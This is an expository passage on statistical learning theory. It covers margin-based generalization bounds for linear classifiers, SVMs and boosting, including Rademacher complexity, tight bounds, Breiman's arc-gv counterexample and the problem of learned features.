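The expected maximum on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. It measures how well the losses of some w can match random signs. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, describe it as the extent to which some function in the class "can be correlated with a noise sequence". (Their definition includes the factor of 2 and an absolute value, so constants differ between papers.)

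The ramp's slope is at most 1/γ in size, so if two classifiers' margins on an example differ by a, their ramp losses differ by at most a/γ. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, the complexity of the ramp losses is then at most 1/γ times that of the margins. Sutherland proves the lemma by replacing losses with margins one example at a time. An example's two possible signs contribute the difference between two classifiers' losses on it. Replacing that with the difference in their margins divided by γ, which is at least as large, can only raise the maximum. The same step would fail for a count of mistakes, which has no finite slope where it jumps.

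### Why the dimension drops out

What remains is the complexity of the margins themselves. Multiplying a random sign by a label gives another random sign, so the labels disappear, and the quantity to bound is the largest value of ⟨w, σ_1 z_1 + … + σ_n z_n⟩/n. This is the largest average margin that any w could achieve if the labels were coin flips. The best w points in the direction of the sum, which makes the maximum the length of the sum divided by n. The expected squared length of the sum is

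Σ ‖z_i‖² + Σ over i ≠ j of E[σ_i σ_j] ⟨z_i, z_j⟩

The second part is zero, because two independent random signs agree as often as they disagree. The first is at most nR². The complexity is therefore at most R√n/n = R/√n. Doubling it and dividing by γ gives the middle term of the bound.

The last term comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity can be from its mean when no single example can change it much. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n.

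The calculation does not use the number of dimensions. The signed sum is a random walk with n steps of length at most R, which typically ends no more than about R√n from its start in any number of dimensions. Dimension can still matter through R. If each of 512 features is about 1 in size, the feature vectors have length √512 ≈ 23, so the same γ is about 23 times smaller relative to R than it would be for vectors of length 1.

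Rescaling the features multiplies γ and R by the same factor, so only the ratio γ/R matters. If every feature vector z has length R, an example's margin divided by R is the cosine of the angle between w and yz, which is their correlation when both are scaled to length one. The bound then requires this correlation to exceed γ/R for most training examples.

The margin bound appears to conflict with a classical result that every learning algorithm has an error of order d/n on some source of data in d dimensions. IISc resolves the conflict by observing that the margin loss on such data would be large even at small thresholds, so the bound would hold but be useless.

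### What the bound gives in numbers

CIFAR-10's training set has n = 50,000 examples. With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and no training example below the threshold, γ = 0.1 gives a middle term of 2/(0.1 × 223.6) = 8.9% and a bound of about 9.5%. At γ = 0.02 the bound is about 45%, and below γ = 0.018 it passes 50%, which makes it vacuous for two equally common classes. Lowering the bound to 1% at γ = 0.1 would take about 4.5 million examples, because the added terms shrink only as 1/√n.

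Raising the threshold γ counts more margins as too small but shrinks the rest of the bound. If a classifier has no margins below 0.02 and 3% below 0.1, the bound falls from 45% at the lower threshold to 3% + 9.5% = 12.5% at the higher one. Strictly, the bound holds only if γ is chosen before seeing the margins. IISc gives a version that holds for all thresholds at once, but it doubles the middle term and adds a small extra one, which raises 9.5% to about 19%. Fixing ten thresholds in advance and applying the original bound to each with δ/10 loosens the bound less, by under 0.2 percentage points.

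A test set gives a tighter bound than these figures. With 10,000 held-out examples, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the observed error, at the same 95% confidence, whatever the classifier and its margins. A margin bound is mainly useful for explaining how a linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can do well on new data.

### Support vector machines

The bound suggests looking for a w with few small margins relative to its length. Support vector machines (SVMs) do this. In the hard-margin form, which requires that a linear classifier can separate the classes, the machine finds the shortest vector v with y_i⟨v, z_i⟩ ≥ 1 for every example. Scaled to length one, v has a smallest margin of 1/‖v‖, so the shortest v gives the widest margin. The soft-margin form lets example i fall short by an amount ξ_i ≥ 0 and minimises

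‖v‖² + λ Σ ξ_i

where λ sets the price of falling short. At a threshold of 1, each ξ_i is at least the ramp loss on that example, and the complexity term grows with ‖v‖. The objective therefore has the same form as the bound, as IISc points out. Minimising the ramp loss directly would fit the bound more closely, but the ramp is not convex, so finding the minimum is much harder.

Neither the bound nor the machine depends on the number of dimensions, so the feature vectors can be enormous. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that returns the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors without computing the vectors. The widely used Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features. The derivation above used R², the maximum squared length of a feature vector. Bartlett and Mendelson's complexity bound, which holds for any kernel, instead uses the average squared length, which is the average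 of k(x_i, x_i), so a few very long feature vectors raise this bound less. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) describes the good practical performance of machines that use kernels as the puzzle that much of this theory was developed to explain.

### Sharper bounds, from 1999 to 2025

An error rate near zero is easier to estimate than one near a half. If the true rate is p, the rate observed in n examples typically differs from p by about √(p/n), which is about 1/n when p is about 1/n. A bound should therefore get tighter when the margin loss is small, but the Rademacher bound does not. Bounds that do are called first-order bounds.

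Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the earliest margin bounds for linear classifiers in 1999, one for zero margin loss and one for the general case. Bartlett and Mendelson removed the logarithms from the general bound. In *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* (2003), McAllester interpolated between the two cases, using a method that starts from a prior distribution over classifiers. Grønlund and colleagues improved the interpolation, and Larsen and Schalburg brought it to its final form in 2025.

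The table shows what each bound adds to the margin loss L, for R = 1 and without the terms in δ. Each formula has an unspecified constant in front. The last two columns use n = 50,000, γ = 0.1 and a constant of 1, so their values can be used to compare the formulas but are not valid bounds.

| Bound | Added to the margin loss L | L = 0 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | (ln n)²/(γ²n) if L = 0, otherwise the square root of this | 0.234 | 0.484 |
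| Bartlett and Mendelson | 1/(γ√n) | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| McAllester | √(L ln n/(γ²n)) + ln n/(γ²n) + √(ln n/n) | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| Grønlund and colleagues | √(L ln n/(γ²n)) + ln n/(γ²n) | 0.022 | 0.068 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | √(L ln(e/L)/(γ²n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.014 | 0.040 |

Grønlund and colleagues removed the last term of McAllester's bound, which remains even when L is zero and is the largest term for wide margins. Both their bound and McAllester's are still weaker than the plain Rademacher bound when L is large, because of the ln n under the square root. Larsen and Schalburg replace this ln n with ln(e/L), which is close to 1 when L is large and grows only as L approaches zero. They concede that one might call the improvement "small in magnitude". It is still of interest because no further improvement of this kind is possible.

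### The random-projection proof

The proofs of the last two bounds handle the infinitely many possible w by rounding them to a finite list of classifiers. For such a list, one can bound the gap for each classifier and add up the failure probabilities, which contributes a term of about ln(length of the list)/n to the bound. But a fine enough grid of vectors in d dimensions has a number of points exponential in d, so the bound would again depend on the dimension.

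Grønlund and colleagues therefore first project all the vectors into k dimensions with a random matrix A whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/k. By a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the inner product ⟨Aw, Az⟩ differs from ⟨w, z⟩ by more than ε with probability at most about exp(−ε²k), up to constants in the exponent. They then round each coordinate of Aw at random to a neighbouring multiple of 1/√k, so that the average rounding error is zero. The rounded vector almost always belongs to a list of about exp(ck) points, for some constant c, and the size of this list doesn't depend on the original dimension.

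The margin makes the rounding harmless. An example with a margin above γ still has one above γ/2 after rounding unless the inner product changes by more than γ/2, which happens with probability about exp(−γ²k). Increasing k makes the rounding more accurate but the list longer. Grønlund and colleagues need rounding failures to be negligible, so they take k to be about (ln n)/γ², which produces the ln n in their bound.

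Larsen and Schalburg need only a k of about ln(e/L)/γ². Rounding then fails noticeably often, but it fails about as often on new examples as on training examples, so most of the resulting error cancels when the training loss is subtracted from the true risk. They show that, after all inputs are rescaled to length one, the probability of a rounding failure depends only on the margin, because a random Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction and so only the angle between w and z can matter. Like the ramp loss, this probability is a function of the margin, but its slope is much smaller, about exp(−γ²k)/γ, so the contraction lemma gives a small bound on the error that does not cancel. A further argument uses a sequence of larger grids to cover the rare cases in which the rounded vector is unusually long. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis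 Sets* (2025) extends the method to the voting classifiers that boosting produces.

### What "tight" means

The claim that no further improvement is possible rests on a lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues. For each suitable γ, n and level τ of margin loss, they construct a source of data on which, with constant probability, some w has margin loss at most τ and a true risk that exceeds its margin loss by at least a constant times

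√(τ ln(e/τ)/(γ²n)) + ln(γ²n)/(γ²n)

This matches Larsen and Schalburg's upper bound up to constants.

If we write D for 1/γ², the second term becomes D ln(n/D)/n. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) shows that for linear classifiers in d dimensions, with no condition on margins, the worst-case true risk of a classifier with no training errors is of order d ln(n/d)/n. The second term has the same form, with 1/γ² in place of the dimension. At γ = 0.1, 1/γ² is 100, so a classifier with a million features behaves in the worst case much like one with a hundred.

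"Tight" here means that some source of data and some w come close to the bound. On any particular dataset, the true risk may be far lower, and a sensible algorithm might not choose the bad w. Grønlund and colleagues address the second point with another lower bound, which holds for whatever vector an algorithm outputs. It lacks the logarithms, and for τ = 0 it is of order R²/(γ²n). Some algorithm could therefore improve on the upper bound, which covers all w, by a logarithmic factor, but none can improve on it by more for every source of data.

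### Leaving one example out

The SVM reaches this lower limit, and the proof uses only the SVM's own solution. To compute the leave-one-out error, we remove each training example in turn, find the widest-margin classifier for the rest, and test it on the removed example. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, prove that this error is at most R²/(γ²n), where γ is the widest margin on the full training set. They credit the result to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and show that it needs no assumption about where the data came from.

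Their proof uses the fact that the SVM's vector v is a weighted sum of the examples, v = Σ β_i y_i z_i. The weights β_i are never negative, and they add up to ‖v‖² = 1/γ². Examples with positive weight are called support vectors. Let u be the solution without example i, and let h be the amount by which y_i⟨u, z_i⟩ falls short of 1, or zero if it doesn't. Putting the example back forces the solution to move a distance of at least h/‖z_i‖, which raises its squared length by at least h²/‖z_i‖². But the weight β_i limits this rise to at most β_i²‖z_i‖². Therefore

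h ≤ β_i ‖z_i‖² ≤ β_i R²

If there is a mistake on the removed example, its h is at least 1. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the sum of h over all examples, which is at most R² Σ β_i = R²/γ².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the machine makes at most 100 leave-one-out mistakes, however many examples there are. With 50,000 examples, that is at most 0.2%, compared with 9.5% from the Rademacher bound. With γ = 0.02, the limit rises to 2,500 mistakes, or 5%, and the Rademacher bound rises to 45%.

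If the examples are independent draws from one source, each removed example is new to the classifier trained on the others, so the leave-one-out error equals the true risk on average. This average is over possible training sets, which limits what the result guarantees for the one at hand. Suppose some linear classifier has a margin of at least 0.1 on everything the source can produce. The mean risk is then at most 0.2%, so the risk can exceed 4% for at most one training set in twenty, which is a crude guarantee but still better than 9.5%.

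A sharper one took until 2020. An SVM's solution does not change when one removes examples that are not support vectors, and a small subset of the training set is enough to reproduce it. *Stable compression scheme* is the name for a method with these properties. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) used this to prove a risk bound of order d/n + ln(1/δ)/n for SVMs. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, replaced the dimension with the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of an SVM that separates its training data is at most a constant times

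R²/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n

There is no ln n, and this does not contradict the lower bound above, which concerns the worst w with a given margin.

Hanneke and Kontorovich prove the same bound for the Perceptron, a 1950s algorithm that is not designed to maximise the margin. It goes through the examples in order, adds y_i z_i to its weight vector whenever it makes a mistake, and stops after a full pass without mistakes. If some classifier separates the data with margin γ, the Perceptron makes at most about R²/γ² mistakes before stopping. The bound on its test error depends on the widest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the data, even though the Perceptron's final classifier may have a tiny margin. Both algorithms require separable data, and one mislabelled example can make the data inseparable. The bounds based on margin loss tolerate such examples.

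### Why the spread of the data matters too

All these bounds describe the data by at most a length and a margin, but two datasets with the same length and margin can require very different numbers of examples. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2013), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, looked for a quantity that gives the right number for each data distribution. They considered algorithms that minimise the margin loss at γ, and asked how many examples these algorithms need to get within ε of the best achievable margin loss.

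Two older estimates of the number of examples needed are d/ε² and B²/(γ²ε²), where d is the number of features and B² is the average squared length of a feature vector. Both can be far too large. For example, suppose there are 1,001 independent features with mean zero. The first has variance 1,000 and the others have variance 0.001 each. Then d and B² are both 1,001, so for γ = 1 both formulas give thousands of examples. Far fewer are needed, because the first feature accounts for nearly all the squared length but has only one weight to learn, and the other thousand features together have a mean squared length of 1.

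The margin-adapted dimension k_γ combines the two ways of counting. It is the smallest k such that, after setting aside the k directions in which the data extend furthest, the average squared length of what remains is at most γ²k. In terms of the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … of the matrix E[zzᵀ], which are the mean squared lengths along the data's principal directions,

k_γ = the smallest k with λ_(k+1) + … + λ_d ≤ γ²k

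In the example, k_1 = 1. In general, k_γ is never more than d or B²/γ², rounded up.

A case closer to neural networks has 512 features and a mean squared length of one. For γ = 0.1, the older, length-based count B²/γ² is 100. If the data spread evenly over all 512 directions, k_γ is 84, so the older count is about right. If instead 99% of the squared length lies evenly in nine directions, the number spanned by a simplex of ten class vectors, k_γ is only 9, even though the margin, mean squared length and dimension are the same.

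Sabato and colleagues prove that k_γ/ε² examples are enough for any source of data, up to logarithmic factors, and that at least on the order of k_γ are needed when the features are independent and have light tails, as Gaussian features do. The two limits differ by a factor of 1/ε², so the gap between them grows as the target error rate shrinks. The lower limit does not extend to all data, and they show that for more general sources the eigenvalues alone cannot determine how many examples are necessary. The eigenvalues in the formula are those of the source, and eigenvalues computed from a small sample can be quite different.

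## How are margin and correlation linked in boosting, and did larger margins lower its test error?

Boosting builds an accurate classifier by taking a vote among many simple rules. A rule h outputs +1 or −1 for every input, and it may be right only slightly more often than a coin flip. Typical rules are small decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input, or decision stumps, which apply only one. Kearns and Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether one can always build an accurate classifier from rules this weak. Schapire proved that one can, and he and Freund later made the idea practical with the AdaBoost algorithm, as Høgsgaard recounts in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026).

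The vote is a linear head on the feature vector z = (h_1(x), …, h_k(x)), which contains the outputs of all k available rules. The weight vector w gives each rule a nonnegative share of the vote, and the shares sum to one. The margin y⟨w, z⟩ is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one, so an example with 70% of the vote for the correct label has a margin of 0.4. The k available rules are fixed before training, although training determines which of them get votes.

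### The edge of a rule

Give each training example i a weight D_i, with the weights adding up to one. The edge of a rule h under this weighting is

edge = Σ D_i y_i h(x_i)

A right answer adds D_i to the sum and a wrong one subtracts it, so the edge equals 1 − 2 × error, where the error is the total weight of the examples the rule gets wrong. A rule with an error of 40% has an edge of 0.2, and random guessing has an edge of 0 on average. In *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity the correlation of the rule with the labels. The edge is also the cosine of the angle between the lists with entries √D_i · y_i and √D_i · h(x_i), because both lists have length one and their inner product is the edge. It differs from the Pearson correlation. For example, if 90% of the weight is on examples labelled +1, a rule that always answers +1 has an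 edge of 0.8, but its Pearson correlation with the labels is undefined.

### Margins and edges come from the same table

Write A_ij = y_i h_j(x_i), which is +1 if rule j is right on example i and −1 if it is wrong. Averaging a row of this table with the vote shares gives the margin of one example. Averaging a column with the example weights gives the edge of one rule. Averaging over both gives the same number in either order:

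Σ D_i · margin_i = Σ w_j · edge_j

The left side is at least the smallest margin, and the right side is at most the largest edge. So for any vote and any weighting, the smallest margin is at most the best rule's edge.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the best choices on the two sides meet. Treat the table as a game in which one player chooses D to make the double average small and the other chooses w to make it large. According to the theorem, it makes no difference to the result which player chooses first. If w comes first, the best reply is to put all the weight on an example with the smallest margin. If D comes first, the best reply is to give all the votes to the rule with the largest edge. Therefore

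largest achievable smallest margin = smallest value, over all weightings, of the best rule's edge

Kakade gives this proof in lecture notes titled *Boosting*. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010) prove the result differently in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability*. They credit Freund and Schapire with first using the theorem to connect weak rules with separability.

A game with three examples and three rules, each wrong on a different example, shows both sides at work.

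| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Margin with equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Example 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Example 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Edge with equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |

No other vote can raise the smallest margin above 1/3, because the margin of example i is 1 − 2w_i and at least one rule must have a third of the votes or more. Similarly, no weighting of the examples can push the best edge below 1/3, because the edge of rule j is 1 − 2D_j and at least one example must have a third of the weight or less.

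Under neural collapse, the pairwise margin and the correlation between two class vectors add up to a constant, so one falls when the other rises. In boosting, the correlation is between features and labels, and a higher correlation permits a larger margin. The boosting result doesn't require collapse and holds for any finite table of right and wrong answers. It is weaker in that it equates two optimal values, whereas the identity for class vectors gives the margin of a particular network. We therefore cannot compute a trained vote's smallest margin from the edges of its rules.

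Boosting usually assumes that under every weighting, some rule has an edge of at least g. The equality also shows that this assumption is demanding, because it implies that some vote has a margin of at least g on every training example. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer point out that the assumption fails if the training set contains two copies of one input with opposite labels. When each copy gets half the weight, every rule has an edge of zero.

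Their remedy is to cap each example's weight at 1/q of the total. The smallest best edge then equals the largest achievable average of the q smallest margins. With 1,000 examples and q = 100, if the best edge is at least g under every permitted weighting, then some vote has margins of at least g on at least 90% of the examples.

### How AdaBoost raises margins

AdaBoost starts with equal weights on the examples. In each round it looks for a rule with a good edge g under the current weights, and adds that rule to the vote with weight

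α = ½ ln((1 + g)/(1 − g))

It then multiplies the weight of every example the new rule got wrong by e^α, multiplies the others by e^(−α), and rescales the weights to add up to one. This brings the new rule's edge to zero, so the next round must use a different rule.

In the three-example game, rule 1 starts with an edge of 1/3. The update changes the example weights to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives rule 2 an edge of 1/2. After the next update, rule 3 has an edge of 2/3. The rules' shares of the vote are then about 0.20, 0.32 and 0.47, and the examples' margins are 0.59, 0.35 and 0.05. All three examples are classified correctly after three rounds, but the smallest margin is still far below the best possible value, 1/3.

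Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, proved a general guarantee. If every round's edge is at least g, then after T rounds the fraction of training examples with margins of at most γ is no more than

[(1 − g)^(1−γ) · (1 + g)^(1+γ)]^(T/2)

The bound on the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds T when γ is at most g/2. With an edge of g = 0.2, all of 50,000 training examples have margins above 0.05 after about 1,100 rounds. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because edges tend to fall over the rounds as weight moves to harder examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer note that AdaBoost may not reach the largest possible minimum margin, even in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

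### Test error after the training error reaches zero

The best-known evidence for margins comes from the "letter" benchmark, which has 26 classes. Schapire and colleagues ran AdaBoost on it with C4.5, which builds decision trees. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the trees' combined vote made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 8.4%. By round 1,000 the test error was 3.1%, although the classifier contained more than two million tree nodes. Older theory, whose bound on test error grew with the number of rounds, predicted that such a large classifier would do worse on new data.

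The training error could not change after round 5, but the share of training examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7% at that round to zero by round 100.

The researchers also ran bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all the trees equal votes. Its test error with 1,000 trees was 6.6%. In their experiments with C4.5, bagging left as many as half of the training examples with the maximum margin of 1, whereas AdaBoost lowered the largest margins while raising the smallest. This suggests that the smallest margins matter most. However, each graph comes from a single run, and adding trees changes much else about a classifier besides its margins.

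Their bound has the same form as the margin bounds for linear classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every vote satisfies

true risk ≤ margin loss at γ + C · √((ln n · ln k/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n)

where C is an unspecified constant. The number of rounds does not appear. Nor does the length of the feature vector, which would be 1,000 for a million rules. The bound contains only ln k, which is about 14 in that case, because the vote shares add up to one and no single feature is larger than 1 in size. The proof approximates the vote by a small random sample of its rules, which a wide margin makes safe.

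The bound matches the shape of the learning curve, but AdaBoost's actual test errors were far below it. Schapire and colleagues calculate that, for a million rules, the bound becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples.

### Breiman's counterexample

If larger margins lower test error, an algorithm that makes them larger still should beat AdaBoost. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, put this to the test with an algorithm called arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in the weight it gives to a new rule:

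α = ½ ln((1 + g)/(1 − g)) − ½ ln((1 + m)/(1 − m))

Here m is the smallest margin of the vote so far. A new rule gains votes only if its edge exceeds m. The equality proved above implies that the best rule's edge equals m only when the vote is already optimal. If arc-gv finds the rule with the largest edge in every round, the smallest margin of its vote converges to the largest possible value.

Theory also seemed to favour focusing on the smallest margin, because when that margin is fixed, Breiman's bound on test error shrinks roughly as (ln n)/n, much faster than the √((ln n)/n) of Schapire and colleagues' bound. But in his experiments, with 100 rounds and 16-leaf trees, arc-gv had higher margins than AdaBoost throughout the distribution and a higher test error in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

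Breiman, and separately Grove and Schuurmans, also took votes produced by AdaBoost and altered them to maximise the smallest margin. Schapire and colleagues concede that this raised the test error more often than not. In one of Breiman's experiments, with only 351 examples, the error rose even though every margin had increased. Schapire and colleagues argue that this result does not contradict their bound, which gives no useful limit on the error for so small a dataset.

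### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the comparison on five datasets in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*. They needed 500 rounds before arc-gv's margins were clearly higher. The table gives averages over ten random splits, with arc-gv first in each pair. Depth is the number of questions on a tree's longest path.

| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
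|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.04 and 2.46 | 0.64 and 0.61 | 9.71 and 7.86 |
| Ionosphere | 7.69 and 3.46 | 0.97 and 0.77 | 8.89 and 7.23 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.76 and 0.96 | 0.95 and 0.88 | 7.47 and 7.41 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.38 and 2.04 | 0.53 and 0.49 | 7.39 and 6.70 |
| Splice | 3.45 and 3.18 | 0.46 and 0.42 | 7.12 and 6.67 |

Breiman had given every tree 16 leaves to keep the rules equally complex, but Reyzin and Schapire found that arc-gv still chose deeper trees than AdaBoost. Deeper trees use longer chains of questions, and allowing greater depth makes many more tree shapes possible. A margin bound predicts lower error from higher margins only if the two algorithms choose from equally rich sets of rules. The individual trees give some evidence that arc-gv's set was richer. On the breast cancer data, a typical arc-gv tree did 4.1 percentage points worse on test data than on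 training data, compared with 3.5 for an AdaBoost tree, and arc-gv's gap was also larger on the other four datasets.

The explanation fits some rows better than others. For digits 1 and 7, the depths are almost the same and the trees' gaps are 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's test error is nearly double. The large difference on the ionosphere data was measured on test sets of only 36 examples.

Stumps allow a cleaner comparison because they are all about equally complex. With 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but AdaBoost had much higher average margins on all five, for example 0.27 against 0.07 on the breast cancer data. Arc-gv had raised the smallest margins by lowering most of the others. AdaBoost's test error was lower on four datasets, mostly by small amounts. Reyzin and Schapire never found a class of equally complex rules for which arc-gv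 had higher margins overall, so they could not test the margin explanation directly.

### Bounds that use the whole distribution

The stump experiment suggests that the smallest margin is the wrong summary, but Breiman's bound for it was still the sharper one. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, removed this difficulty. Let L be the margin loss at γ, and let B = ln n · ln k/(γ²n). Leaving out the terms in δ, the older bound adds a constant times √B to L, and theirs adds a constant times

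B + √(L · B)

For 50,000 examples, a million rules and γ = 0.5, B is about 0.012. With the constants set to 1 for comparison, the older bound adds 11 percentage points whatever L is. The new one adds 1.2 points if L is zero and 4.7 if L is 10%. The new bound holds for all thresholds at once, so one can choose the threshold that minimizes it. Under mild conditions, the minimized bound is at least as sharp as Breiman's. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues had also obtained a sharper bound than Breiman's by choosing the best threshold. They found that AdaBoost usually had a larger margin at that threshold, and a lower test error, than a variant called LP-AdaBoost.

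Gao and Zhou call their results "a complete answer to Breiman's doubt". That is true of his theoretical argument but not of his experiment with trees. In that experiment, arc-gv's margins were higher than AdaBoost's throughout the distribution, so for the same set of rules, Gao and Zhou's bound on test error would also be lower for arc-gv. Explaining arc-gv's higher test error still requires another factor, such as tree depth.

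Reyzin and Schapire had suggested maximising the average or median margin instead. Gao and Zhou show that the average alone is not enough either, using three classifiers with the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0. They therefore give a second bound that includes both the average and a measure of the spread of the margins.

Their first bound is close to the best possible. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) proves a lower bound that nearly matches it, and *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* closes the remaining gap for finite sets of rules. Like the matching bounds for linear classifiers, these results concern the worst case.

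### Gradient boosting does better with smaller margins

Gradient boosting uses trees that return real numbers, each fitted to reduce the remaining errors. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a popular gradient booster, after 200 rounds using trees with the same number of leaves. To define margins, the paper rescaled each tree so that its largest output had an absolute value of 1. AdaBoost comes first in each pair.

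| Dataset | Test error (%) | Average margin | Spread of tree outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 3.31 and 2.91 | 0.170 and 0.028 | 0.969 and 0.025 |
| Boone | 5.89 and 5.52 | 0.311 and 0.082 | 0.917 and 0.056 |
| Higgs | 27.7 and 25.1 | 0.075 and 0.018 | 0.990 and 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 26.8 and 26.0 | 0.148 and 0.142 | 0.973 and 0.214 |

LightGBM had lower test error and a smaller average margin than AdaBoost on all four datasets. Tree depth does not reconcile this with the usual explanation that larger margins lower test error, because LightGBM's trees were on average at least as deep as AdaBoost's. LightGBM's margins on Forest Cover also shrank quickly during training.

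Margins in LightGBM can shrink as trees are added because most trees barely affect most examples. On Forest Cover, only about one tree output in 5,000 had an absolute value above 0.95. Suppose all trees have equal votes, the first tree classifies an example correctly with an output of 1, and every later tree outputs 0 for it. After t rounds the example's margin is 1/t, even though nothing has made the prediction less reliable.

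Grønlund and colleagues proved a bound that takes this into account. For each example, they average the squared difference between the trees' outputs and the vote. They then combine these averages over the training set, in a way that emphasises the large ones, to get the spread in the table. Where Gao and Zhou's bound has 1/γ², theirs has the larger of spread/γ² and 1/γ, up to constants. For rules that output only ±1, the average for an example with margin m is exactly 1 − m², which is why AdaBoost's spreads are close to 1 and the new bound hardly improves on Gao and Zhou's for it.

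On Forest Cover, using each algorithm's average margin as γ, the old factor 1/γ² is 35 for AdaBoost and about 1,280 for LightGBM. The refined factors are 34 and 36. The new bound therefore no longer wrongly predicts that LightGBM should do much worse, but these values are too close to predict which algorithm should do better. When Grønlund and colleagues plotted the refined factor over a range of thresholds, it slightly favoured LightGBM. They also found agreement with the test errors on the other datasets, but caution that this does not prove that small outputs are the real or only explanation.

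### The tight bound for AdaBoost

The worst-case error of AdaBoost itself was not settled until 2026. The bounds for finite sets of rules did not fully cover it, because many useful sets of rules are infinite. Theorists measure the richness of an infinite set by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

Suppose that AdaBoost can find a rule with an edge of at least g under every weighting of the training set, and that it runs for at least 4(ln n)/g² rounds. Høgsgaard proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true risk is at most a constant times

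v ln(ng²/v)/(ng²) + ln(1/δ)/n

The proof first shows that after that many rounds, every training example has a margin above g/4. It then uses a new margin bound, whose proof idea came out of conversations with ChatGPT 5.5, to limit the true risk of any vote whose margins are all at least this large. An earlier lower bound shows that for some data source and some way of finding rules, AdaBoost's error is this large, up to a constant, over a wide range of sample sizes. The best previous upper bound was too large by a factor of up to (ln ln(ng²/v))².

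This settles how AdaBoost's worst-case error depends on the edge, the richness of the rules and the number of examples. It also confirms that AdaBoost needs more data than the best possible algorithm, as *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) had shown. Larsen and Ritzert's *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) had presented an algorithm that needs less data, and the best possible error rate does not include the logarithm in AdaBoost's. For v = 10, g = 0.2 and 50,000 examples, ignoring constants and the δ term, the leading term is 2.6% for AdaBoost and 0.5% for an optimal method. According to *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), a majority vote among three large-margin classifiers reaches the optimal rate, at least for the average error over training sets.

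The theorem does not show whether AdaBoost or arc-gv is better. If g is the smallest best edge over all weightings, no vote can have a smallest margin above g, so arc-gv can improve on AdaBoost's guaranteed g/4 by a factor of at most four. This improvement changes the margin bound by only a constant factor, and the bound already contains an unspecified constant. The theorem also requires a positive edge under every weighting, so it does not apply to data in which identical inputs have opposite labels.

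## What changes when the features are learned from the same data?

The bounds for linear classifiers require features chosen without using the training labels. Ordinary neural network training breaks this condition because the feature extractor and the head learn from the same examples. Large margins on those examples may then mean only that the extractor has memorised them.

Suppose someone labels 50,000 images +1 or −1 by flipping a coin and trains an extractor flexible enough to send all images labelled +1 to a unit vector u and the rest to −u. With w = u, every training example has a margin of 1, the largest possible. The fixed-feature bound, with a threshold just below 1, would limit the true risk to 0.9% + 0.55%, or about 1.4%. The actual risk is 50%, because no classifier can predict coin flips. Real networks come close to this case, as Inception did when Zhang and colleagues trained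 it on random labels.

The proof fails at the ghost-sample step, which relied on swapping a training example with a new one without changing any probabilities. Once the extractor has seen the training labels, the feature vectors of training examples and new examples have different distributions, so the swap can change the probabilities. For this reason, *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measures the geometry of a network's features only on held-out data.

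Taking the maximum over all extractors as well as over w repairs the proof, but the complexity then has to cover every extractor that training could have produced. If the extractor can give any image any feature vector of length R, it can match every pattern of random signs with an average margin of R, compared with at most R/√n for fixed features. The middle term of the bound becomes 2R/γ. No margin can exceed R, so this term is at least 2 at every useful threshold, and the bound is vacuous.

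### Fresh data over frozen features

The fixed-feature bound holds again if one freezes the extractor and fits a new head, called a linear probe, to examples that were not used to train the extractor. Because the extractor does not depend on these examples, it counts as a fixed function, like a hand-designed one, however many layers it has.

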